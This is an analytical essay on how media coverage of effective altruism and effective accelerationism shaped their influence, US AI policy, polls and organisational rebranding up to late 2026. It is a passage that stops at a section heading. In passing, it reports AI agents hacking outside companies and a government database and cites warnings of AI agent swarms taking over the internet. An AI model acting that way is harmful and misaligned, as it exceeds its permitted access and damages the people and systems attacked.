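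Much of the coverage was unfriendly. Loughborough University's *Pints and pratfalls* notes that The Sun, a right-wing tabloid, accused the party of racism or xenophobia as readily as the left-wing Daily Mirror did. Murphy and Devine suggest that voters who distrust newspapers may take a hostile article as a recommendation, and the same could be true for other outsiders. Many accelerationists also distrust journalists, so a scornful profile may not put them off.

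Votes are also an incomplete measure of influence. UKIP's vote share collapsed at the 2017 general election, falling by 11 percentage points, but a year earlier Britain had voted to leave the European Union, as the party wanted.

### Fame and the student left

Todd Gitlin was president of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a leading organisation of the American student left, and later studied how The New York Times and CBS News had covered it. His 1980 book, *The Whole World Is Watching*, argues that the coverage helped make SDS a mass organisation and that this growth led to its downfall.

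Douglas's *In Praise of The Whole World Is Watching* summarises the frames that Gitlin identified. Reporters made light of the student protesters' age, hair and clothes, presented them as deviant, and undercounted them. They also gave undue prominence to small groups of opponents. At a march on Washington in April 1965, antiwar protesters outnumbered counter-demonstrators by at least 150 to one, but The Times printed a photograph cropped so that the two groups looked equal in size.

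The coverage became far more hostile that October, and SDS grew. Two newspaper columnists accused it of having a "master plan" to sabotage the war effort by urging men to evade the draft, and the attorney general told reporters there might be prosecutions. The plan combined proposals SDS had already rejected. Even so, about 1,000 people took out national memberships, raising the total by roughly a third to more than 4,000. One student who came to sign up said that if people were going to call SDS communist, he wanted to be on its list.

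Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) was not ready for the newcomers. Its national office had 12 to 15 workers, and SDS had no programme on the military draft for them to join. Communication was so poor that, according to one of its officers, local chapters found out what SDS was doing from the newspapers. The press could therefore shape how members understood the organisation.

According to a set of reading notes on the book, *Gitlin* (2011), a movement comes to depend on the media when it has a narrow social base and specific goals for the whole of society. This dependence becomes destructive when the movement also has revolutionary ambitions at a time when no revolution is likely, and unacknowledged doubts about who has the right to lead. SDS had no clear way to decide who spoke for it, and some of its leaders began to pursue celebrity.

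The notes also include the fair objection that the press may have portrayed SDS as a threat to mainstream American values because it was one. Another problem for Gitlin's account is that the Vietnam War was escalating throughout this period and would have made many students more militant whatever The Times printed. Gitlin studied a single movement, so he couldn't compare SDS with a similar group that reporters had ignored.

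Gitlin's conditions fit e/acc better than EA. E/acc had a narrow base, wanted to transform the whole economy and had no procedure for choosing leaders. Its first newsletter had four authors, but a popular podcast later introduced one of them, Guillaume Verdon, as the movement's creator. EA's base is narrow too. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which EA members had an average age of 32 and were 75% white and 69% male. But EA has its own funders, forum and career advisers, so it needs the press less than SDS did.

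### What reporters can do about it

For *The Oxygen of Amplification*, Phillips (2018) interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media, mainly about coverage of internet trolls, conspiracy theories and white nationalists around the 2016 US election. All the reporters acknowledged that even critical articles could help the people they covered, and most were deeply worried about this. Just as many were deeply worried that if they ignored these people, a less knowledgeable reporter might cover the story badly, or the ideas might spread unchallenged.

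Jokes made the decision harder. Younger reporters who had grown up with online trolling often assumed that racist memes were ironic and wrote about how funny and bizarre they were. Older reporters, and those from groups under attack, tended to treat the same memes as sincere. Phillips argues that the combination gave the far right more visibility than either approach would have done alone. Writers on e/acc face a milder version of this problem, because its followers mix jokes with physics and it isn't always clear whether they mean "the will of the universe" literally.

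Newsroom habits also encourage amplification. One is "iterative reporting", the expectation that journalists will cover whatever other journalists are covering. This can make a movement seem to be growing when only its coverage is growing. If one magazine profiles a group of 200 people and four others follow, there are now five articles about the same 200 people.

Phillips recommends three tests before publication:

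- Has the story spread beyond the community it concerns?
- Would reporting it bring some social benefit, such as starting a new conversation or adding to an existing one?
- Could it harm someone, for example by encouraging readers to attack a source or imitate a crime?

For claims that are plainly false, reporters should also ask whether readers would learn something from the correction or could act on it. If a story meets none of these criteria, they should leave it alone for now. If they publish, they should say how many people are involved and why they trust the number, instead of writing that "trolls" or "the alt-right" did something. They should also avoid giving attackers and their victims equal space to comment on an attack.

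These recommendations come from experienced people, but interviews can't measure how much any article helped a group. Phillips was also writing about harassment and bigotry, while e/acc has lawful political aims, so the argument for keeping quiet about it is much weaker.

Some of the advice is still useful. A newspaper feature on e/acc in June 2022 would have failed the first test, because hardly anyone outside a small group on Twitter had heard of it. By July 2023 it would have passed, since well-known investors had put the label in their profiles. The advice about numbers would have improved nearly all later coverage, which rarely indicated how many accelerationists there were.

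### E/acc before and after its press profiles

For its first 14 months, from May 2022, e/acc spread through posts, memes and audio chats, with almost no attention from large news organisations. That doesn't fit the idea that press coverage made the movement influential, because its influence should then have grown after the coverage began. Nobody seems to have published a monthly record of its followers, so we can't tell how fast it was growing.

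The most valuable endorsements also came before the coverage. Business Insider already reported in the headline of its July 2023 article that Andreessen had embraced the theory. He and Garry Tan of Y Combinator had added "e/acc" to their profiles, which was a large part of why the movement was news. Kevin Roose of The New York Times later gave a similar reason for taking it seriously. In this case, support from a few powerful people clearly increased coverage.

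Coverage could have helped e/acc gain influence after that. Newspapers in several countries reported Andreessen's manifesto in October 2023, and the OpenAI crisis in November introduced e/acc to many people outside Silicon Valley. Citation Needed observes that these people had first heard of EA through the rise and fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Within weeks the phrase had reached the US cabinet. At a defence forum in December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that moving fast and breaking things, an attitude she associated with "effective acceleration", was too dangerous with AI. Although she was rejecting the idea, her remark is the clearest early sign of the movement's vocabulary reaching a senior official, and the timing suggests that she or her staff had picked it up from the news.

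Effective accelerationism received friendlier mentions after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, referred to it by name, and other technology executives looked forward to less regulation.

US policy then moved in a direction accelerationists liked. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In July the administration released its AI Action Plan, with a first section called "Accelerate AI Innovation". In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

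None of this refers to e/acc, and the resemblance is only partial. The Action Plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and stronger enforcement of export controls, which a movement hostile to regulation had not asked for. The word "accelerate" is also weak evidence of a link. In February 2019, three years before e/acc existed, the White House announced an AI initiative titled *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

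A statistical test like Murphy and Devine's would be difficult to run for e/acc. May 2022 to the end of 2023 is only 20 months, and measuring monthly changes with three months of lags uses up four of them. That leaves 16 observations to estimate eight coefficients in each equation, even before controlling for elections. Weekly data would help, but the test would still need a measure of influence to replace UKIP's polls. The number of profiles containing "e/acc" would show how popular the label was, which may have little to do with how many officials agreed with the movement.

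### Investors, an election and China

The policy changes of 2025 have at least three explanations that don't depend on coverage of e/acc.

The first is investors' money and connections. Andreessen was arguing for building more technology long before e/acc, including in 2011 and 2020 essays that Citation Needed treats as forerunners of the manifesto. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced their support for Trump in July 2024. Trump later chose Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at their firm, as a White House adviser on AI, and made another investor, David Sacks, responsible for AI and cryptocurrency policy. People with this access can get their message to the president without a meme account. White argues that EA and e/acc are both better at helping rich people justify their choices afterwards than at guiding decisions. If she is right about Andreessen, e/acc gave him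 a slogan for policies he would have wanted anyway.

The election is an even simpler explanation. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, and the party had opposed business regulation for decades. If the Republicans had lost in November, much of that order would probably have stayed in place, no matter how many articles about e/acc had appeared.

Competition with China also gave officials a reason to hurry. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had made that argument in 2021, before the term e/acc existed. It became more urgent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. The Action Plan was titled *Winning the Race*, and its opening pages were about global dominance rather than e/acc's ideas about entropy.

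These explanations overlap. An investor could believe in the race with China, give money to a candidate and enjoy the memes. Coverage of e/acc may also have made it easier for him to say in public that he wanted faster AI, by showing that other successful people agreed. That effect would be hard to detect, because it would change what people were willing to say more than what they wanted.

On the available evidence, press coverage gave e/acc a wider audience and a place in the standard account of the AI debate, but there is little sign that it changed US policy. Even accelerationists with far better connections than e/acc's founders sometimes lost badly, as when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

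### EA after FTX and the OpenAI crisis

EA is a useful comparison because it got more coverage than e/acc and because people have tried to measure how well known it is. A YouGov survey of 1,000 people put the share of Americans familiar with EA at 22%. Moss (2023), in *Are 1-in-5 Americans familiar with EA?*, thought this very unlikely to be true, because many people say they have heard of a phrase when they haven't.

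Moss drew on an earlier survey of 6,130 people, described in Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, checked whether people who claimed to know the term really did, then gave one estimate by a permissive standard and another by a stringent one. It later repeated the exercise for *Pulse 2024* and *Wave 2 of Pulse*.

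| Survey of US adults | Claimed to have heard of EA | Permissive estimate | Stringent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, before FTX collapsed | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 2% | Under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

A small rate of false claims can explain the gap between the columns. If 2% of people have heard of the term and one in ten of the rest wrongly say they have, about 12% of respondents will claim to have heard of it (2% + 0.1 × 98%).

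The first survey came before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the other two came after both that scandal and the OpenAI crisis. Neither event seems to have made EA widely known. The apparent fall in awareness is more likely due to differences in the questions or the checks than to millions of people forgetting the term in two years. But if the coverage had made EA much better known, we would expect at least one of the columns to rise.

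Most readers evidently don't remember EA after a newspaper devotes two-thirds of a page to it. Still, 1% of American adults is more than two million people, far more than the 10,000 or so who belong to the movement. National surveys also can't show how well known EA is among officials, journalists and AI researchers, where a few people can have a lot of influence.

Most people who had heard of EA liked it. In *Pulse 2024*, 51% of people who met the stringent standard for having heard of EA viewed it positively and 38% negatively, compared with 70% and 22% under the permissive standard. The better-informed group was more critical, perhaps because it had read more about FTX, though people who follow the news also differ from others in many other ways.

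The movement's own measures of engagement fell more sharply. The EA Newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month before FTX collapsed and lost about 150 a month afterwards. Traffic to an introductory web page fell to its lowest level since 2017. *EA EDA* (JWS, 2024) found that use of the EA Forum declined during 2023.

Members lost confidence too. About 40% of those asked said the FTX crisis had made them less likely to associate with EA. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* describes a later survey in which 46% wanted more change in response to FTX, and trust in leading EA organisations was slightly lower than in December 2022.

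Coverage explains only part of this apparent harm from scrutiny and lost allies. FTX's founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, so FTX's bankruptcy directly reduced EA's funding. Several EA organisations also paused or reduced their efforts to recruit people, which would have slowed growth even if no newspaper had mentioned EA's connection to FTX. Coverage told people about the fraud, but the fraud would have damaged EA's reputation however they learned of it.

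No one has measured a comparable effect from the OpenAI crisis. Much of the decline had already happened by then, and nobody has separated the consequences of that week from the continuing effects of FTX. Growth eventually returned. In *CEA is growing again*, the Centre for Effective Altruism reported a 25% increase in the number of people engaging with it, and its newsletter had nearly 64,000 subscribers. All the awareness surveys predate US officials' campaign against EA in 2026, so they can't show whether those attacks made it better known.

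By contrast, JWS found that AI safety became the most discussed topic on the EA Forum in 2023, even though use of the forum fell that year. Outside the movement, ChatGPT had made AI a concern for people with no interest in EA. As with UKIP, an idea associated with a group spread while the group was in trouble.

### Does "fringe" fit either movement?

Bail called a group "fringe" when its message was far from what most organisations were saying. By that standard, only some of each movement's beliefs are fringe.

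Fear of catastrophe from AI is not a fringe view. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Field's survey, more than three-quarters of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although few of the scientists surveyed by University College London named extinction as their greatest worry. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

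Not all of that concern comes from EA. Hinton's worry that machines might become cleverer than their makers doesn't depend on a philosophy of charitable giving. Fewer people share EA's more distinctive beliefs, such as the claim that the interests of people who might live in a million years should count as much as ours. A journalist could reasonably call that view unusual, but it would be misleading to apply the same description to everyone who signed the statement.

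E/acc has a similar mixture of common and fringe views. Many investors, executives and officials want AI to develop quickly with few rules, and they have won elections and written policy. Hardly any of them say they want this because the universe favours the production of entropy, and most don't appear willing to let machines replace humanity.

In their research on amplification, Bail and Phillips were concerned that coverage had given rare and hostile ideas an undeserved place in public life. Reporting that a Nobel prizewinner fears an AI catastrophe, or that the White House wants to move faster on AI, does not do that. The risk is greater when a reporter uses the most eccentric members of a movement to represent a common opinion.

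## What happened when US officials took up the framing in 2026?

In September 2026, Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism by name and blaming it for fear of AI. They left out e/acc. The Pentagon's slogan instead set EA against "Americanism", which put the administration itself in the role the media had given to accelerationists. The attacks brought EA a burst of attention, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they changed what Americans think of AI or of the movement.

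### Earlier attacks

David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, was using the accelerationists' vocabulary at least a year earlier. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". That October he criticized Anthropic's motives, accusing it of spreading fear to win regulation that would benefit it and hurt start-ups.

According to *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a post and discussion on the EA Forum, Sacks later called Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI safety, a "censorship power play". He also shared a blog post alleging that effective altruists had infiltrated the conservative right. The forum post's author belonged to both Humans First and EA, so Sacks was right that the two overlapped. But the author was also a conservative who had spoken at a National Conservatism conference, and one shared member is poor evidence that EA was running the group.

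The Pentagon had a separate quarrel with Anthropic over the possible use of the company's models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down, according to ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026). In February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk.

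Hegseth's best-known remark about EA fits that quarrel better than it fits an argument about extinction. He complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Nolan and Forlini quote this in Fortune alongside statements from September, and the pairing makes the officials' complaints look more alike than they were.

Hostile essays about EA were also circulating before the campaign. In July, Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026), reprinted from the magazine Compact, accused effective altruists of treating a parent's preference for their own child over a distant stranger as an evolutionary defect. Trump's allies made much the same charge two months later.

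### From the "hoax" to the accord

The September campaign followed warnings from the heads of AI companies. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that without a slowdown, AI could be capable within six to twelve months of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet.

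Trump rejected the warnings on Monday 14 September. He told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate", his name for the allegations about his 2016 campaign and Russia, and to his own impeachments.

By the next day a Pentagon account on X had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner reports that Sacks, by then a former AI czar but still a Trump adviser, described organisations linked to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argued that the tougher rules they wanted could make the country less competitive.

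*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published in Semafor on 17 September, reported that the administration was portraying effective altruists as the enemy.

A week later Axios obtained a memo that had begun circulating inside the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser accused EA of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also listed Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the EA network, pointed to her husband's former job leading a philanthropy that funded AI safety, and called these ties "The Anthropic knot".

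Each accusation in the memo has some basis in fact. Some effective altruists work on shrimp welfare, and longtermists give weight to people not yet born. But caring about shrimp doesn't require valuing them above families, and much of EA's money goes to saving living children from diseases such as malaria. The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and the rights of "digital minds", though Curi and Caputo note that it doesn't directly tie these to Amodei.

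Calling Amodei a founder of effective altruism is also an exaggeration. He was not one of the three Oxford founders, though Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, places him "among the very first EAs". Amodei says he is not a member, and Anthropic has been distancing itself from the movement.

About six weeks before the midterm elections, sources told Axios that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. One source close to the administration objected to Amodei's "globalist approach to innovation". A senior official recalled that months earlier, colleagues had advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

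On Friday 25 September, a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to the supply chain designation, allowing the Pentagon to keep removing the company's models from its systems. But two days later, Trump told reporters that he was having dinner with Amodei that night.

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry on 29 September. Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Fifteen days earlier, Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The sequence suggests that the administration attacked EA to argue against regulation, and that it still dealt with the people it was attacking.

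Nolan and Forlini similarly argue that opponents of regulation used culture-war language about EA to discredit a much broader anxiety before it led to legislation. They add that the administration feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown would hurt the stock market.

Press coverage may have made EA a more convenient target by leading political advisers to associate it with fear of AI. But Sacks moved in the same circles as the accelerationists and could have learned the vocabulary from them. The dispute with Anthropic would also have given the Pentagon a reason to attack the company even if no journalist had written about EA.

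### How news outlets handled the label

Some of the main reports gave readers enough information to question the officials' account. Scribner explained in Axios what EA is and said that AI safety was a focus for "some parts" of it. Curi and Caputo reported that concern about AI safety had become bipartisan and that EA had many other causes. They also mentioned that Altman, Hassabis and Musk had called for a slowdown, which a theory about Amodei and his relatives can't easily explain.

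Yet Scribner also introduced EA as the new villain in a "battle over how fast AI development should move", which repeats the slow-to-fast scale of the 2023 coverage, with the administration at the fast end. The summary of Gold's article described effective altruists as focused on reducing harm from AI, which leaves out those who work on malaria or farm animals. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complained that the administration and the media were singling out AI safety, and said that many effective altruists, even some who work on AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone.

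Other outlets added to the hostility. The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report that eNCA carried in November.

Several reports also made the campaign sound more official than the evidence supports. Axios had reported that the memo's author was not a White House employee, but six weeks later AFP called it "a White House memo". Many writers attributed the "Americanism" post to the Pentagon as a whole. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that the account belonged to the research and engineering office, Michael's own office, so the post and his Fox News interview were not independent signs of the department's opinion.

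The same thing happened with Trump's remarks. Axios called EA "Trump's new AI bogeyman" in a headline, and the summary of *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in The Nation, described the president as denouncing the movement for "AI doomerism". But those of his remarks that Scribner quotes are about AI and don't mention EA, though Trump may have attacked it by name elsewhere. To report that Trump says a cult invented the danger, and not just that he says the danger is a hoax, reporters needed a quotation from him saying so.

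Reporters could cover these events without using the label. In its story about the dinner, which ABC News published, the Associated Press explained Amodei's call for a slowdown, the court ruling and the growing worry about powerful systems without mentioning EA. Readers missed some of the reasons for the hostility towards Amodei but learned what he and the government disagreed about.

Criticism of EA came from the left as well as the right. Torres, who had long opposed the movement, criticized it again the same week as the Pentagon's post. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA because it justified hoarding wealth. Gyauch-Lewis was equally scornful of the administration and described the Pentagon's post as "seemingly unprompted", though the company leaders' warnings the previous week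 probably prompted it. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

Disliking EA therefore didn't mean supporting the administration, and not everyone who feared AI sided with EA. One commenter on the EA Forum described conservative Christians who object to machines thinking for people, and some who see the danger from AI as the fulfilment of prophecy. Among Democrats, Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

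### Did public opinion change?

Nolan and Forlini asked whether the attacks would neutralise EA "or give it the biggest platform it's ever had". They thought anti-AI sentiment had grown since the campaign began, and cited the Politico poll on the risk that AI will destroy humanity.

That poll is weak evidence because of its timing, and a single poll can't show growth anyway. Common Dreams reported it on 16 September, two days after Trump's "hoax" remark. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also reported it and linked it to the industry's warnings. Pollsters usually need several days to interview people and weight the answers, so most respondents had probably answered before the campaign started.

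Later polls also found widespread concern:

| Poll | Reported | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 16 September | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| CBS News | About 18 September | Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped |
| Quinnipiac University | 30 September | 73% are concerned about a potential threat to human survival; 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies |
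| AP-NORC | 8 October | 64% think AI is developing too fast; about eight in ten want it kept under human control |

Quinnipiac's question would probably have produced a higher figure even if both pollsters had asked on the same day, because a person can be concerned about a threat while thinking it unlikely. The difference between 63% in the first row and 73% in the third is therefore not evidence of a rise. Quinnipiac University's commentary in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs.

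To measure the campaign's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after it. Even then, two polls of 1,000 people could differ by about four percentage points by chance (1.96 × √(2 × 0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.042). The officials are very unlikely to have persuaded most of the country that fear of AI was a hoax, since Quinnipiac and AP-NORC found such large majorities afterwards.

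There is also little sign that the attacks made concern about AI partisan. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, describes bipartisan concern about jobs and little confidence in either party to manage AI. A year earlier, the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey had also found that AI was not a polarised issue. But the parties could have moved apart on the risk of extinction without moving apart on jobs.

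Any rise in fear during September could have come from other events of those weeks, whatever the officials said. Newspapers were reporting that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database, and Anthropic disclosed hacks by its own models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that month that public attention to the risk had surged. Company leaders' calls for a slowdown were also front-page news. The campaign was partly a reaction to these events.

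### Did EA gain or lose?

EA certainly got more coverage. In October, Gyauch-Lewis wrote that it was "back in the news in a big way", and The Economist put it on its cover. The interest lasted into the winter and reached other countries. In late November, Puel (2026) gave French readers a half-hour introduction to EA in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, which Puel called the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution.

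Much of this attention was unfriendly. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accused the movement of spending more and more of its money on its own members. On 6 December, the conservative columnist Atwell (2026) was still attacking it in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* on Townhall.

Wikipedia page views suggest that the campaign drew less public interest than the headlines implied. In the EA Forum discussion, one member called the campaign the most serious public relations crisis in the movement's history. Another replied with data showing that views of EA's Wikipedia page had risen less than during the OpenAI board crisis and much less than during the collapse of FTX. Within a month, views had fallen far below their peak.

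The first member raised an obvious weakness of page views. Somebody who reads in an angry post on X that EA is a cult may never look it up, so the figures are a better measure of how many people became curious than of how many formed an opinion.

The same member claimed that EA had become infamous among "tens of millions of people" who had never heard of it before. A survey could test that. Twenty million people would be more than 7% of American adults, while Rethink Priorities found that about 1% really knew the term in 2025. Its survey of 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024 would also be a good baseline, but it has not published a comparable survey conducted after the campaign.

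A poll that asked people whether they had heard of EA could miss even a large change. Suppose true awareness tripled from 1% to 3%, and one in ten of the people who hadn't heard of EA said they had. The share saying they had heard of it would rise only from 10.9% to 12.7%. Two polls of 1,000 people could differ by more than that, nearly three points, through chance alone.

Evidence about the movement's size comes mainly from its leaders. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "we're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York in mid-October. AFP gave no attendance figures, and some participants had probably made their plans before the attacks. The centre had reported renewed growth before September, so a good autumn could have continued that trend. Robinson's remarks make a sudden collapse unlikely but can't show that the campaign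 brought in recruits.

Singer (2026), whose essay on the drowning child helped to inspire EA, made a bolder claim in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. He cited The Economist's finding that most people familiar with EA's principles support it, and contrasted this with Trump's poor approval ratings. But Rethink Priorities had already found in 2024 that a narrow majority of well-informed people favoured EA. Similar support in 2026 would suggest that the attacks had done little damage within this group, but it would not measure opinion among the far larger number of people who first heard of EA from its opponents.

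The campaign may also have had opposite effects on different people. One participant in the forum discussion suspected that some effective altruists welcomed it, because an attack from Trump could attract young people on the left. The conservative member feared that EA would become "just another leftist activist movement". Opposite shifts in opinion could leave the national average unchanged. This would happen if, for example, 40% of the public supported Trump and their opinion of EA fell by nine points, while everyone else's rose by six (0.4 × 9 = 0.6 × 6). Pollsters would have to report the results by party to detect such shifts.

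## Has the framing changed how researchers and organisations work?

Since 2023, several organisations concerned with AI risk have changed their names or how they describe themselves. None has cited media coverage of two opposing camps as a reason. The best evidence that the framing has had an effect is that Anthropic's leaders distance themselves from effective altruism, but the collapse of FTX also explains much of that.

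An effect of the framing is documented if the coverage is given as a reason for the change, either by someone involved or in a record from the time. It is plausible if the timing and motives fit but other causes could also explain the change, and unsupported if the only link is that the change came after the coverage. None of the effects considered here is documented by this standard.

### Avoiding the label

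In 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. She said she was no expert, didn't "identify with that terminology" and thought the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles for Anthropic's model Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo quote both women as evidence that Anthropic has been working to distance itself from the movement.

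Many effective altruists found these answers evasive, given the company's ties to the movement. Dario Amodei, for instance, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. In a later interview, Daniela Amodei compared herself to someone whose views overlap with a political ideology but who has no political affiliation. Her position is coherent, since a person can share some of a movement's ideas without joining it.

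FTX gave Anthropic a strong reason to want distance from EA. Scribner describes Sam Bankman-Fried as EA's standard bearer until his fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation. He had also invested in Anthropic, which needs large businesses to trust it and would not want them to associate it with him.

Coverage of the OpenAI crisis may have added to this. When effective altruists discussed the Wired interview online, one wrote that many people in AI and technology wrongly believed OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman for EA reasons. If so, a mistaken explanation of the firing gave other AI companies a reason to avoid the label. But this is one person's impression, and another participant guessed that at most a fifth of people in technology recognise the name. The interview also took place after both events, so its date doesn't help separate their effects. Statements that Anthropic's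 leaders made in the year between the two would be a better test. The distancing is well documented, and the framing plausibly contributed.

Effective altruists disagree about whether people who work on AI should keep the label. Some sympathise with anyone who avoids it when talking to a journalist who may be searching old statements for the most damaging one. Others think this makes the problem worse, because each person who drops the label avoids a small risk, but the movement loses someone whose reputation would have helped it and the remaining members look worse by comparison.

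Financial ties to AI companies are another argument for separation, unrelated to press coverage. Some of EA's largest donors were early investors in Anthropic, and one participant guessed in 2025 that people sympathetic to EA might hold Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another participant pointed out that this creates a conflict of interest when EA organisations propose rules for AI companies, and suggested a firewall between donors with a stake in Anthropic and the staff who decide on grants.

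### Open Philanthropy's new name

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by its director of communications, explains why. For most of its history the organisation had worked mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and many outsiders thought the two were the same. By early 2025 it was also working with many other donors, about a dozen of whom had contributed to a fund of more than $125 million against lead poisoning. People often confused it with better-known organisations, which the director doesn't name. "Open" had referred partly to unusual transparency, such as publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and this became impractical as the organisation grew.

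The director mentions neither effective altruism nor coverage of AI. A sceptic could reply that no organisation would admit that it was trying to escape a bad reputation. The director, the first person to hold that job, started in the summer of 2024, less than a year after Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. Journalists were among those who had complained that it was hard to tell what the organisation did.

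But a new name would have been a poor way to escape the EA label, because the old name didn't mention EA. The organisation still chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, which is the standard EA method. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) stressed that its mission was the same and that it wanted to help more donors. Ten months later, when officials attacked EA, Scribner called the organisation "EA-linked" and gave both names. This evidence doesn't support the idea that the framing caused the name change.

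### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also hoped that greater public confidence in AI would encourage people to use it and help the economy grow.

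The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its remit in November 2023 had included social harms, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Its stated priorities therefore changed, although Kyle said its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Kyle kept the risk of losing control of AI in the institute's work, though it was the obvious thing to drop if ministers had come to see AI safety as one camp's project and wanted to please the other. Ten days after the announcement, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country could not ignore them. The institute instead gave up work on bias, which matters most to AI ethicists, a group that two-camp stories usually leave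 out. Kyle wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias.

Critics remained worried about the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, saw the government agency's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of AI.

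Only one of Kyle's reasons, that the new name matched "public expectations" of such an institute, could easily have come from press coverage. He didn't explain how he knew what the public expected. American politics is a more likely influence. Kyle made the announcement three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris playing down AI safety, and Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's language with the Trump administration's. That June the US Commerce Department also dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's decision to drop bias is documented, but no evidence supports the idea that the framing played a part in it.

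### Safety and ethics researchers

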